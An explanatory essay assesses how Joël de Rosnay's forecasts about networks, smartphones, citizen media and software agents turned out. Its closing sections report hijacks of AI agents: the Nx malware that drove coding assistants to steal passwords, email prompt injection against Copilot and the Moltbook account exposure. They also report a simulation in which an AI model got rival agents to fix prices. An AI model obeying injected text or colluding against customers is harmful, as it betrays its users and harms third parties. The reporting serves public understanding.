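# Joël de Rosnay's forecasts of the future and how they turned out

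## How does Joël de Rosnay forecast, and which of his claims can be checked?

Joël de Rosnay (born 1937) is a French biologist and science writer who has published forecasts about networks, biotechnology and intelligent machines since the 1970s. His own CV, *Joël de Rosnay Resume*, on the site Crossroads to the Future, begins with research in biology and computer graphics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He then served as scientific attaché at the French embassy in the United States and, from 1971 to 1975, as scientific director of a European venture capital company. From 1975 to 1985 he was director of research applications at the Institut Pasteur, a biomedical research institute in Paris. He was later director of forecasting at the Cité des sciences et de l'industrie, a public science museum in Paris, until June 2002. His best-known books are *Le Macroscope* (1975), an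 introduction to systems thinking, *Le Cerveau planétaire* (1986), on how communication networks link brains and computers, and *L'Homme symbiotique* (1995). He founded AgoraVox, a news site written by its readers, in 2005 and published *La Révolte du pronétariat* in 2006.

### The book about 2020

*2020, les scénarios du futur* is de Rosnay's only book with a target year in its title. It grew out of lectures he gave at the Cité des sciences in January 2006. A small publisher, Des idées & des Hommes, issued it in 2007 with a preface by the science journalist François de Closets. De Rosnay's list of his works, *Books*, on Crossroads to the Future, offers that edition free as a PDF and as sound files. The large Paris publisher Fayard brought out its own edition in 2008 and reprinted it in 2009 and 2013. The subtitle translates as "understanding the world that is coming", and librarians filed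 the book under technological forecasting, among other subjects.

De Rosnay's later comments on the book are the best guide to its forecasts. In March 2011 an interviewer asked him about Web 4.0, his name for the new era of the internet that the book announces. He explained it as the arrival of "clickable" environments, which a person can query or command through a phone or a sensor. He then described a Web 5.0 of connected clothes and watches.

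These dates affect how much credit a forecast deserves. Apple put the first iPhone on sale in June 2007, after the lectures of January 2006 but before the Fayard edition, so a claim about smartphones deserves more credit if it appears in the lectures. A claim known only from the 2011 interview counts as a 2011 forecast, even if the book may have anticipated it.

### Prospective and prediction

De Rosnay belongs to a French tradition called *prospective*, the practice of exploring possible futures to guide action. In *Risque et prospective*, Gaudin traces the term to Gaston Berger (1896–1960), who was in turn a company head, a philosopher and a senior civil servant. Gaudin contrasts the tradition's civilian roots in French planning with the military roots of similar work in the United States, where the air force sponsored the research that became the RAND Corporation.

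Hugues de Jouvenel, who then ran the Futuribles group, the main French centre for such studies, gave the classic short statement of the philosophy in *Invitation à la prospective* (2004). He argues that nobody can know the future, because it does not yet exist, but people can influence it. Prospective therefore has two jobs, which are to explore what could happen (exploratory prospective) and to work out which future people want and which policies would lead there (normative prospective). De Jouvenel sets out the steps in order: define the problem and choose a time horizon, describe the system, gather data and hypotheses, construct scenarios, and only then outline the strategic choices.

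### Reasoning back from an imagined future

De Rosnay calls his own forecasting method the retroprospective approach. He described it to the researcher Federico Casalegno in a conversation published as *Une vision du futur* (Casalegno, 1998). Someone who extrapolates projects separate present trends forward. De Rosnay instead collects present facts that he thinks carry the future in them, combines them into a model of a later state of the world, and visualises how people would live in it. He then looks back from this imagined future and asks which path, structure or intermediate stage leads towards it. This lets him rank current events by importance, which he says makes decisions easier. He also moves back and forth between the model and the present to check that they are consistent. He describes the model as a starting point, temporary and open to revision.

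(The journal *Futuribles* uses the same word for something else. Articles under its heading *Retroprospective* look back at old forecasts, as in a piece of April 2026 on the future as people saw it in 1986.)

His main example is the cybionte, a name he coined from "cybernetics" and "biology". It is a hypothetical planet-sized organism made of people, machines and networks, in which humans act as cells or neurons. De Rosnay told Casalegno that it was a hypothetical model and a useful metaphor for one possible stage of evolution. He also said that it already existed in a primitive state, would never be born in a single step, and would never be finished. He cared little about its precise date, which he said might fall in the first or second half of the next millennium.

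De Rosnay places symbiotic man, the central idea of *L'homme symbiotique* (1995), within this model. The term means a human being in close partnership with the machines and networks that humanity has built to extend its brain, senses and muscles. He contrasted symbiotic man with the superman and the "biorobot" that others forecast, and made his own forecast conditional on people managing to build the partnership.

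One answer in the interview comes close to showing how such a picture could guide a choice in 1998, although de Rosnay did not present it that way. An organism regulates itself through feedback, so a society that resembles an organism needs channels that carry information from its base up to its decision-makers, which electronic networks can supply. But feedback that arrives too fast makes a system swing, and he warned that instant public answers to questions from national leaders would produce passing and irrational enthusiasms. He concluded that societies should keep their slow intermediaries, such as local councillors and members of parliament, because they damp the swings. This advice is usable whether or not a cybionte ever comes into being.

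The check for coherence is the weak step in de Rosnay's method. He selects facts because they point towards the model, so it is unsurprising that they later fit it. The check can expose contradictions within the model, but it cannot show whether a consistent model is true. In the interview, he named no observation that would lead him to give up the cybionte.

He used this method long before he named it. The last chapter of *Le Macroscope*, which he also released separately as *Notes de voyage en écosocialisme* (1975), is written as a reporter's notes from a country that has already changed. The notes run from 12 August to 15 October of the year 8 "A.C.", after a great crisis of the world's economies. The country's economy is in balance, with some sectors growing while others shrink. Its citizens vote in electronic referendums on individual terminals, many of them work at home, the birth rate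 stays at replacement level, and energy use remains where it stood in the early 1980s. The reporter explains how each of these things came about, as a historian would. Kirkus Reviews, however, reviewing the English edition, *The Macroscope*, remarked that readers might well wonder how to get from present reality to the ideal system.

### Several futures, or one with a warning?

De Rosnay often speaks of uncertainty. In the 2011 interview he asked whether humanity would manage to live in symbiosis with the planetary organism it was creating, or whether the organism would become a kind of Big Brother, a parasite that destroys humanity. He described himself as sometimes a worried optimist and sometimes a serene pessimist, depending on outside conditions, people's capacity to act and their solidarity. He also said he wants to help people understand the complexity around them and then make them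 want the future, because he thinks people without that desire can neither anticipate the future nor create it together. This aim gives him a reason to favour attractive forecasts.

His talk to French voluntary associations in October 2008, the year of the Fayard edition, is built the same way. According to Henry Noguès's summary for La tribune fonda's *Les enjeux de la société de la connaissance* (2010), de Rosnay expected networks to let people produce knowledge together. He warned of "digital autism" and a dry, selfish society unless people combined their digital ties with strong social ones. If they did, he expected them to create their future together.

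De Rosnay's good and bad futures are alternatives in that the outcome depends on a condition he states, but they share nearly everything else. In both, the networks spread, people and machines grow together, and something like a planetary organism takes shape. He does not describe a world in which the networks stall, split into national blocs or matter less than he thought. Nor does he say how much solidarity would be enough, or how anyone would measure it. When the 2011 interviewer asked whether he was too optimistic in expecting selfish individuals to become cooperative, he replied that he did not think so, and that society was already moving that way. In these interviews and talks, he offers one expected path with a warning. He was more tentative about the 1975 scenario, which he closed by calling it one scenario among others and admitting that it was largely a dream.

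Other scenario work in French prospective considers a wider range of futures than de Rosnay does. Futuribles, in *Qu'est ce que la prospective ?*, asks practitioners to imagine both the continuation of present trends and breaks in them. Theys and colleagues, in *Scénarios pour le XXIe siècle*, developed six scenarios for the century, from the most positive to the most worrying, which differ according to the choices people make. Désaunay and de Jouvenel (2021), in *Rapport Vigie 2020*, assembled sixteen scenarios of rupture. Futuribles International gave these a horizon of 2040 to 2050, so readers in 2050 will be able to check which came about. De Rosnay belongs to this community, and *Futuribles* (2020) listed him on its steering committee. He shares its aim of informing action but has been less strict about setting time horizons and considering competing scenarios.

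### The trouble with undated models

*L'information et la société interactive*, published in the journal *Futuribles*, does not class *Le Macroscope* as a real work of futurology, partly because its scenarios have no explicit dates. A stronger objection is that a model without a date cannot be proved wrong, since its author can always say that the time has not yet come. The cybionte has a thousand years in which to appear, so that forecast is also nearly impossible to refute.

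De Rosnay wrote in *The Macroscope* that it was "neither possible nor even necessary" to say precisely when the scenario would take place, because he meant to stimulate thought. He told Casalegno that the model's advantage was that it sheds light on the present. On this view, a scenario is not false just because events turn out differently.

That is a fair defence of the cybionte as a tool for making decisions, but it still has to be shown that the tool improves them. Matheu, discussing what prospective is for, quotes the forecaster Bernard Cazes's criterion that it should permit decisions that bring the future closer to our preferences than it would otherwise have been. This is even harder to check than a date, because nobody can observe what would have happened if de Rosnay had not written.

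The defence is also hard to reconcile with the credit he accepts for correct forecasts, since anyone who takes that credit must also be judged on the forecasts that failed. In *L'avenir de l'humanité réside dans l'intelligence collective augmentée*, an interview for the newspaper *Le Temps*, Logean (2017) introduced him as a man who had predicted the current technological revolutions in *Le Macroscope*. He told her that Elon Musk's new brain-implant company, Neuralink, did not surprise him, because he had talked about such things since 1982 under the name of biotics, his word for the merging of biology and computing.

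### Four tests

Many of his claims are far more modest than his claims about the cybionte, and a good number are scorable forecasts, definite enough in content and date to be judged right or wrong. The difficulties people have had in grading other futurists suggest four tests.

A forecast can be checked only if it is definite. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, drew on a tally of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov was about half right and Heinlein nearer 35 per cent. A reader disputed the verdict on Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, which was marked wrong although a man orbited the Earth in 1961. Whether Heinlein was right depends on what "space travel" means. De Rosnay's 2011 statement that 3.5 billion smartphones would be online in 2015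 is definite enough to check, but his expectation that people would show more solidarity is not, unless someone first fixes a measure.

De Rosnay gave only loose dates for his scenario. He said that some parts could exist in the 1980s and others not before the end of the century, and a "not before" claim can fail only if the thing arrives early. Forecasts for a fixed year can be graded long afterwards. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, could assess a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener because they had committed themselves to a year. In 1974, when de Rosnay was writing his travel notes, the American magazine *Saturday Review* asked leading intellectuals to imagine the world half a century on, and Fast Company Middle East later reported, in *Worried about the future?*, that twenty of them had got a lot wrong about 2024. Even when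 forecasts are dated, a tolerant judge can raise the score a good deal. The software engineer Dan Luu, who rates the record of futurists as poor, examined the widely repeated claim that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil has been right 86 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's admirers reach that figure by counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and adding twelve that were off by a year or two. Without those twelve, the rate is 78 per cent.

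A forecast deserves little credit for describing what engineers are already selling. When asked in 2011 whether people were living in the clickable environment yet, de Rosnay said that they were, thanks mainly to the mobile phone. Part of Web 4.0 therefore described the present by then, and only what he added about how far it would spread and what people would do with it counts as a forecast. The same caution applies to the intelligent agents he described to Casalegno, programs that act for their users across networks, because he said they existed as prototypes.

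De Rosnay nearly always joins a device to a social effect, and the two should be checked separately. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post that gives its author's impressions from reading many old technology predictions, not a systematic survey, suggests why. Futurists have judged fairly well what would become technically feasible, but they have often been too optimistic about timing and have shown little ability to foresee long-term social consequences. De Rosnay's hyperhumanism is the clearest case for checking both parts. He told Logean that artificial intelligence could give people more time for generosity and solidarity. If machines spread as he expected but people used the saved hours for something else, he would be right about the technology but wrong about his reason for welcoming it.

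## What did he expect of the internet and mobile devices, and what happened?

Journalists have credited de Rosnay with foreseeing the networked world. Logean traced the prediction to *Le Macroscope*, published in 1975. In a March 2011 interview, which appears on the site of his consultancy, Biotics, as *Demain le symbionet*, *Québec Science* credited him with foreseeing the revolution of millions of personal computers joined to multimedia networks, but named no book. *Le Macroscope* supports Logean's claim better than the magazine's.

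### The wired home of 1975

In *Information and the Interactive Society*, the fourth chapter of *The Macroscope*, de Rosnay described a "society in real time", where information reaches people before they have to make a decision. He expected the home terminal to look like a combination of television set, telephone and teletype. It would serve as library, news magazine, mail-order catalogue, postal service and classroom. Subscribers would receive a newspaper tailored to their interests, consult a doctor by videotelephone and manage their bank accounts from home. A computer would match people offering something, such as a seat in a car, with people who wanted it. Futuribles calls the chapter a remarkable foretaste of the Internet, and it is a very good account of what people would do on a network.

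He was less accurate about the machinery. His terminals depended on large time-sharing computers, each serving many users at once, and he thought that wide service would probably require cable television companies to cooperate with the firms that ran these computers. Instead, households bought their own computers and, in the 1990s, connected them mostly through ordinary telephone lines. Cloud computing, which keeps programs and data on remote machines, later partly revived the older arrangement. Social Media Today's *L'éco-système internet et les services de demain* summarises an interview in which de Rosnay called the rise of cloud computing inevitable, but the remark has no date, so it cannot be counted as a forecast.

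The best evidence for the claim about personal computers is one sentence in the book's last chapter. In December 1974, de Rosnay wrote that telecommunications and "micro-informatique" had allowed people to create decentralised networks under their users' control. The English version, de Rosnay's *Scenario for a World*, uses "microcomputers". The Altair 8800, the kit that started the American hobby market, appeared in January 1975, so he was early. But he gave no number, and the "millions" came from the magazine.

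Much of the rest of what he forecast extended experiments that were already running. De Rosnay described the ARPA network, the American military research network that grew into the internet, as joining the computers of thirty universities. He also reported that four thousand cable subscribers in South Orange, New Jersey, had answered a survey through their televisions. Chile had gone further with Cybersyn, a plan to run the national economy in real time. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *What is Cybernetics?* (2024), telex machines in nationalised factories sent performance figures and received early warnings until the coup of 1973 ended the project.

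In a footnote, de Rosnay called his account of these services "wilfully futuristic" and "not a technological forecast". But the chapter does contain one dated prediction, that 30 million American homes would have cable television in 1980. According to the American cable industry's own history, there were nearly 16 million subscribers at the end of the 1970s.

He also expected electronic communication to replace so much travel that big cities would split into village-like communities whose inhabitants worked at home. His argument was partly that eight hours of transatlantic flight to meet someone used eight times as much energy as a videotelephone call of the same length. The big cities have not split up, and although video meetings did replace many journeys, they did so only when a pandemic forced the change. Eurostat found that 5.4 per cent of employed people in the European Union usually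 worked from home in 2019 and about 12 per cent in 2020.

France had a public computer network by the time his next book on networks appeared. The word *télématique*, for the union of telecommunications and computing, dates from a government report of January 1978, according to Resendem's *Chronologie télématique France*. By January 1986, anyone with a small terminal, the Minitel, could use computer services through the Télétel network (Revue française des télécommunications, 1986). Only France and West Germany had really committed themselves to such a programme, according to a text of September 1985 reproduced by Histelfrance (2025).

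According to the library summary of de Rosnay's *Le cerveau planétaire* (1986), a "planetary brain" is being born from telematics, satellites and optical fibres, with human brains as its neurons. De Rosnay was right to include optical fibre, which now carries most long-distance internet traffic. The planetary brain itself is an image of a process already under way, with no date or measurable result. In a text on the information society, Biotics (1996), he wrote that the Internet had surprised politicians and senior officials, who were used to developments they could extrapolate.

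### Calls and wireless networks: the deadlines of 2006

In *La révolte du pronétariat*, De Rosnay and Revelli (2006) predicted that in less than five years most of the world's calls would travel over the internet, from mobile devices with free software such as Skype. They were right about the direction, but their deadline was years too early. The research firm TeleGeography estimated that Skype carried about 12 per cent of international calling minutes in 2009, and that internet calling did not overtake the telephone companies' international traffic until 2016.

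The wireless forecasts in the same chapter were less accurate. De Rosnay and Revelli expected dozens of cities to follow San Francisco, which had just announced almost free citywide Wi-Fi. San Francisco's plan collapsed in 2007, and EarthLink, the company behind Philadelphia's network, withdrew in 2008. They also expected WiMax, a wireless standard with a range of thirty to forty kilometres, to do well. Most operators chose the rival standard LTE, and the American operator Sprint began shutting down its WiMax network in 2015. They were right that Wi-Fi would become free in very many places, but travellers now use mobile data for much of their internet access.

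### The clickable environment

In the 2011 interview, de Rosnay made concrete claims about devices, but he gave a year only for the number of smartphones. For the others, 2020 is a fair deadline because the interviewer was asking about a book with that year in its title.

| What he described in March 2011 | Timing he gave | On sale when he spoke? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone as remote control and scanner | Already present | Yes | Near-universal |
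| RFID chips in surroundings | Already present | Yes | Very common, mainly on goods |
| Election posters that speak through a phone | "Soon" | Codes and readers, yes | Possible, but never standard |
| Instant translation of signs | None | Yes, for English and Spanish | Common, in many languages |
| Connected watches and clothes | None | Early models | Watches common, clothes rare |
| 3.5 billion connected smartphones | 2015 | A fraction of that number | Close, if one counts subscriptions |

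The first two rows described the present, so they count for little as forecasts. The habit of using a phone in this way did spread, though often for reasons he had not mentioned. In 2017 he still gave Logean the example of the QR code, a square barcode that a phone camera reads, to illustrate the clickable environment. Four years later the French government required restaurants to check customers' health passes, which most people carried as a QR code on their phones.

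RFID chips are small radio tags that identify an object at short range. De Rosnay listed them with voice, gesture and face recognition as ways for surroundings to recognise the people in them. The RAIN Alliance, an industry body, counted about 45 billion tag chips shipped in 2023. Most of them are attached to clothes and parcels so that shops and carriers can track the goods, rather than to identify the people holding them.

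De Rosnay imagined a traveller in Russia or China pointing a phone at a sign and reading it at once in his own language. This looks like his most accurate forecast, but Quest Visual had already released Word Lens, an iPhone app that did this between English and Spanish, in December 2010, three months before the interview appeared. Google bought the company in 2014, and its Translate app added instant sign translation for Russian in January 2015 and for Chinese in 2016. De Rosnay therefore deserves credit for expecting the technique to spread to harder languages and become ordinary, and both happened well before 2020.

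De Rosnay pictured election posters as metal panels with the candidate's photograph and a code. On the voter's screen, the photograph would start talking and set out the candidate's programme. The metal would resist vandals who tear down paper posters. All of this is now technically possible. The iPhone's built-in camera app has read QR codes since 2017, and campaigns print them on leaflets. He assumed that a feasible improvement would replace cheap paper posters, but French candidates still paste them on the official boards, where vandals still deface them.

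He expected connected devices to be built into clothes, watches, brooches and jacket buttons as part of the symbiotic web, his Web 5.0. In *The Macroscope* he had already called person-to-person communication by wristwatch technically feasible. A few connected watches were on sale in 2011, but the Apple Watch, which made them common, came out in 2015. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 21 per cent of American adults said they regularly wore a smartwatch or fitness tracker. Connected clothes did not catch on in the same way. Google and Levi's sold a jacket with a touch-sensitive sleeve from 2017, and Google ended support for it in 2023. The American company Humane released a device similar to his brooch, a pin with an AI assistant, in April 2024 and switched off its service within a year.

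He also predicted an "optional symbiosis", in which people could unplug whenever they wished. People can turn their devices off, but employers and friends expect them to reply. France gave employees a legal right to disconnect from work in 2017, which suggests that the option needed legal protection.

### Three and a half billion smartphones

De Rosnay's clearest numerical forecast for a specific year is also one of his best, though whether it was right depends on what one counts. He said that in 2015 there would be 3.5 billion smartphones connected to the "symbionet", his name for the network of people and machines. This was a bold forecast, since the market research firm IDC counted only about 300 million smartphones shipped in 2010.

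- **Subscriptions.** Ericsson, the network equipment maker, put smartphone subscriptions at 3.4 billion in its report of November 2015. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that collects such figures, estimated about 3.5 billion mobile broadband subscriptions for that year and more than 7 billion mobile subscriptions of all kinds.
- **Devices.** IDC counted about 1.0 billion smartphones shipped in 2013, 1.3 billion in 2014 and 1.4 billion in 2015, or 3.7 billion in three years. Many owners had replaced or lost theirs by the end of that period, so the number in use was probably somewhat below 3.5 billion.
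- **People.** The research firm eMarketer estimated about 1.9 billion smartphone users in 2015, because many people had more than one subscription or device.

He spoke of connected smartphones, so his figure is most naturally read as a count of subscriptions or devices, and it was close to both. Read as a number of people, it is nearly double the real one. This matters for his wider argument because he gave the figure while asking what would happen when human bodies communicated directly with one another, like cells in a network of neurons, and a person's second SIM card would add nothing to such a network.

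His baseline has the same weakness. He told the interviewer that the world had 5.8 billion mobile phones for 6.5 billion inhabitants, or 89 for every hundred people. The ITU counted 5.3 billion subscriptions at the end of 2010 and nearly 6 billion a year later, so 5.8 billion was a little high for March 2011. His population figure was about five years out of date, since the world had close to 7 billion people. The ITU's figure for the end of 2010 gives a rate of about 77 per hundred. Even that overstates how many people had a phone, because the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, counted only 3.2 billion individual subscribers in 2012. La tribune fonda reported that de Rosnay had said in his 2008 talk that 3.5 billion people already had a mobile phone.

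### The media of the masses

De Rosnay helped to build AgoraVox, an example of the kind of media he was forecasting. The theory behind it, set out in de Rosnay and Revelli, adapts Marx. "Infocapitalists" such as television networks, publishers and record companies own the means of making and distributing content, and they keep that content scarce. The "pronetariat", a class of internet users who can make and distribute content themselves with cheap tools, rises against them. He expected their "media of the masses" to gradually displace part of the mass media and create a real counter-power of citizens.

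Six months after its launch in June 2005, AgoraVox had more than 1,500 writers and nearly 250,000 visitors a month. OhMyNews, the South Korean site it was modeled on, had about 40,000 citizen reporters and a million visitors a day. De Rosnay told the audience of La tribune fonda that by October 2008 AgoraVox was receiving 250 to 300 articles a day. Software sorted the articles by keyword and sent each one to volunteer moderators who knew the subject, and they accepted or rejected it. Readers could then vote to hide unpopular articles or comments.

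AgoraVox survived, but it did not become the model for news. OhMyNews closed its international edition as a news site in 2010. Al Jazeera bought Current TV, Al Gore's channel for programmes by young amateurs and another of the book's examples, in 2013. The book also quotes, with warm approval, a *New York Times* executive who believed that within five years informed people would turn to trusted amateur blogs for the information they needed. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2023 found that only 22 per cent of people in its international survey actively took part in news by posting or commenting, while 47 per cent did not participate at all. In the United States and Britain, active participation had fallen by more than ten percentage points since 2016.

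His forecast about video was more accurate. He and Revelli wrote that within one or two generations young viewers would make their own programmes and move from one amateur channel to another. In May 2025 the ratings company Nielsen found that YouTube accounted for 12.5 per cent of all viewing on American television sets, more than any other media company. Professionals make much of what people watch on YouTube, but amateurs and former amateurs also make a great deal of it.

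The authors misjudged distribution. They expected programmes to pass from computer to computer through file-sharing software such as BitTorrent, with no company in between. YouTube belongs to Google, which chooses what to recommend and takes a share of the advertising revenue. Users gained the means of production, as de Rosnay had hoped, while a few companies kept control of distribution. Sympathetic insiders have had second thoughts too. Marquois, Maubon and colleagues, a group of 57 digital pioneers, looked back on fifteen years of the participatory web and proposed seven routes to a healthier and more responsible digital future.

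### Pyramids, platforms and cooperative citizens

De Rosnay has long expected networks to weaken hierarchies. He told Casalegno in 1998 that pyramids commanded from the top were giving way to networks with fewer levels. In *Inventons une cyberdémocratie pour accompagner la civilisation du numérique*, de Rosnay and Novel (2013) wrote that a real counter-power was beginning to emerge in society, but they also wondered whether people on social networks were building a community or were merely "alone together".

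By 2017 he had identified a new kind of pyramid in what he called "company-states". He complained to Logean that Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft were building digital monopolies on people's health data. The concentration goes well beyond health. The Reuters Institute's 2025 report found six networks that more than a tenth of respondents used for news each week, and Meta owned three of them. The European Commission's first list of "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, in 2023, included all five companies he had named.

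He was less accurate about how these companies could be restrained. He thought governments had few means to resist them and placed his hopes in "citizen co-regulation", in which users coordinate through social networks. So far the strongest constraints have come from governments and courts. An American judge ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and in April 2025 the Commission fined Apple 500 million euros and Meta 200 million under the new law.

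De Rosnay's warnings in 1975 have proved more accurate than his hopes of 2006 and 2013. He warned that interactive systems might cost so much that only a few large firms could develop them, and that these firms would run them in their own interests. He added that a network which constantly questioned home terminals about people's tastes could form the basis of a gigantic electronic file on individuals. In 2024, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that large social media and video companies conducted vast surveillance of their users.

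In 1975 he also warned about instant opinion, writing that if millions of citizens answered a president's questions at once, the effect would be a "social electrocution". He repeated the point to Casalegno in 1998, when he defended elected intermediaries as buffers, yet in the same answer he called the new counter-powers of interactive networks one of the great opportunities for democracy. In November 2018, France's yellow vests organised protests against a fuel tax largely through Facebook, and within weeks the government gave up the planned increase. This was the counter-power he had forecast. But the movement relied on Facebook, one of his company-states, and lacked the intermediaries he had defended, since it had no agreed representatives with whom ministers could negotiate.

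The hardest of these forecasts to judge is that selfish "ego-citizens" would gradually become "eco-citizens" who act together for their town or the planet. De Rosnay credited social networks with starting the change. Volunteering is one reasonable measure of it. Surveys by the polling firm Ifop found that about 23 per cent of French adults gave time to an association in 2010, and about the same share did in 2023, after smartphones had reached most of the population. In 2008, de Rosnay had told an audience from the world of associations that he was surprised and disappointed at how badly they used networks, and compared their websites to the age of the dinosaurs.

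## What did he expect of software agents and AI, and what happened?

De Rosnay thought that networks would become too complicated for people to use without help. He told Casalegno in 1998 that finding one's way among online services, with all their passwords and codes, would be "mission impossible" for the human brain. He expected intelligent agents to serve as the zealous and faithful assistants people would need. Unlike ordinary software, which acts only on the user's instructions, an agent tries to anticipate what its user is likely to do next and, after a breaking-in period, carries out routine tasks by itself.

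### The tasks he gave them

He described the agents' work in enough detail to compare it with later products.

| Task in the 1998 interview | An early product that did it | What AI agents added in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort mail by priority, pass it to colleagues | Gmail's Priority Inbox, 2010 | Reading, drafting and filing mail on request |
| Settle meeting times with other people's agents | x.ai's email assistant, 2014 | Proposing times from the user's calendar, though a person usually answers |
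| Compare prices across hundreds of catalogues | BargainFinder, 1995 | Searching many shops and, in some, paying |
| Follow a share portfolio | Automated advisers such as Betterment, 2010 | Analysing accounts, with limits on moving money |
| Pick out films, programmes and articles | TiVo's video recorder, 1999 | Daily briefings written for one reader |
| Reach a person by phone, fax, email or pager | Google Voice, 2009 | Little, since most people carry a phone |
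| Share out a job within a team of agents | None in common use | Teams for research and programming |

De Rosnay's list of tasks was good, but he expected agents too soon. He said they would "rapidly" form a new population of virtual beings and would soon be indispensable. Within about twelve years, most of the tasks had become ordinary services, run by different companies. But he had described a single assistant that knows its user and handles all of them. Assistants of that kind reached paying consumers 27 years after the interview, in 2025. OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser on the user's behalf, in January and the broader ChatGPT agent in July. Companies were still cautious. In a McKinsey survey that year, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents somewhere in the business, and another 39 per cent said it was experimenting.

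Some of his details look more accurate now than they would have ten years ago. He said agents would carry "permits" and "authorisations" to buy or negotiate. In September 2025 Google published a payment standard for agents built on signed digital "mandates", which prove to a shop what the user has authorised. He also expected agents to divide a task and compare what they found. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a lead agent directing several others did 90 per cent better than a single agent on its internal research test, though it processed about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat.

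Shopping agents are less dependable than he supposed. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers set up a simulated market in which AI agents bought from other AI agents. The buyers strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a seller gained far more by replying quickly than by offering something better. Some shops have also resisted shopping agents. Several online music shops blocked BargainFinder in the 1990s, and Amazon sued the company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site.

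He also predicted that people would post messages in shared spaces for others to consult at any time, as scientists do with posters at a conference, instead of speaking in turn. Agents would manage the order of the messages. This is a fair description of a social media feed, eight years before Facebook introduced its own. But the software that orders a feed works for the company that owns it, rather than for the reader as he had imagined.

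### Borrowed ideas

Little of this was new in 1998. De Rosnay acknowledged that prototypes already existed and said that AT&T, Motorola and IBM were developing intelligent messaging. His interviewer mentioned Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, and his talk of a "digital grandmother". In *Being Digital* (1995), Negroponte had compared the ideal computer interface to a well-trained English butler.

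The closest precedent is *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, a 1994 article by Pattie Maes, also of the Media Lab. It described working prototypes that learned by watching their users and that sorted mail, scheduled meetings, filtered news and recommended entertainment. The "permits" probably came from Telescript, a programming language that the company General Magic announced in 1994. Telescript programs travelled between computers, and their permits limited what they could do and how much they could spend. AT&T built a commercial messaging service on Telescript and closed it in 1996, so de Rosnay predicted rapid growth two years after one of the best-funded attempts had failed.

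De Rosnay added biology to the existing idea of software agents. His agents reproduce like tame computer viruses, form "cultures", colonise whole continents of cyberspace and live in symbiosis with people. He did not invent the agent, but he deserves credit for recognising which laboratory projects mattered and for explaining them to a wide public.

### A different mechanism

De Rosnay described agents as expert programs, which in computing at the time meant programs that apply rules written by specialists. They would be "object-oriented", meaning built from self-contained units that each hold some data and the procedures for using it, which would make them easy to adapt. They would move around the network themselves and improve through genetic algorithms, in which a computer makes many slightly altered copies of a program, tests them, keeps the best and repeats the process.

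Today's agents depend on a language model, and nobody writes its rules. In Nota's *Interview avec François Fleuret* (2023), the computer scientist explains that engineers write a program containing adjustable numbers, start with random values and change them little by little until the program works. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then trained further with rewards for useful answers and completed tasks.

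Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a mailbox or a web browser. The model receives a goal and a list of the tools, then generates a text request to use one. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The model usually stays in a data centre throughout, and only messages cross the network.

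A programmer can read the rules of an expert program and find the faulty one. Fleuret says that people do not know how a trained model does what it does, and that it can give several different answers to the same sentence. De Rosnay expected agents to gain skill from each errand, but a model normally does not. Its developer retrains it from time to time, and between trainings the agent relies on stored notes about its user and its past work.

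Researchers still pursue his evolutionary idea. In 2025 the company Sakana AI and academic colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that rewrites its own code, tests the variants and keeps an archive of promising ones. Its score on a standard set of software repairs rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Even in this system, only the code around the language model evolved, while the model itself stayed the same.

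De Rosnay did not mention artificial neural networks when he explained to Casalegno how agents would work, though the method was already available. Le Temps' *Il faut qu'on parle de ChatGPT* (2023) traces AI's decade of rapid growth to techniques similar to the neural networks of the 1990s.

### Agents turned against their employers

De Rosnay's best forecast about agents was his warning that they would know everything about their employers' habits, preferences and secrets, and that someone could therefore kidnap them on the network and use them against those employers.

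A real case came in August 2025, when attackers slipped malicious code into Nx, a widely used programming tool. On computers where it was installed, the code looked for the user's own AI coding assistants, started them and instructed them to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It then posted what it had collected on a public website.

More often, researchers have shown that an attacker can redirect an agent with words alone. An agent receives its orders as text, just as it does web pages and emails, so it may obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a message. Security specialists call this prompt injection. In June 2025 the firm Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant disclose a company's private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been harmed. In December 2025 OpenAI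 wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Modern attacks differ from the one de Rosnay pictured, in which a program was captured while it travelled. Computer scientists were already studying that danger in the 1990s, when they worried that a hostile computer might tamper with a visiting agent. Today's attackers don't need to capture the agent. They leave instructions where it will read them, or steal the keys that let it into its user's accounts. But de Rosnay was right that the underlying danger arises because an assistant must know a great deal about its user to be useful.

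Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, came close to both the kidnapping and the "cultures" he forecast. Agents posted there in large numbers, some of them about an invented religion. The security company Wiz soon found that outsiders could access the site's database, including keys that would have let them take over about 1.5 million agent accounts. Wiz also found that only about 17,000 people were behind those accounts and that the site didn't check whether posts came from an AI, so Moltbook is weak evidence that agents form cultures by themselves.

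### Agents that organise

He also warned that agents negotiating over difficult subjects might organise among themselves to oppose demands or refuse certain constraints. There is less evidence for this, and most of it comes from tests.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, ran a simulation in February 2026 in which several models managed competing vending machines. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices, and they raised them together. The agents organised without being told to, but they did it to earn more money, which was the goal they had been given. Customers would have lost out.

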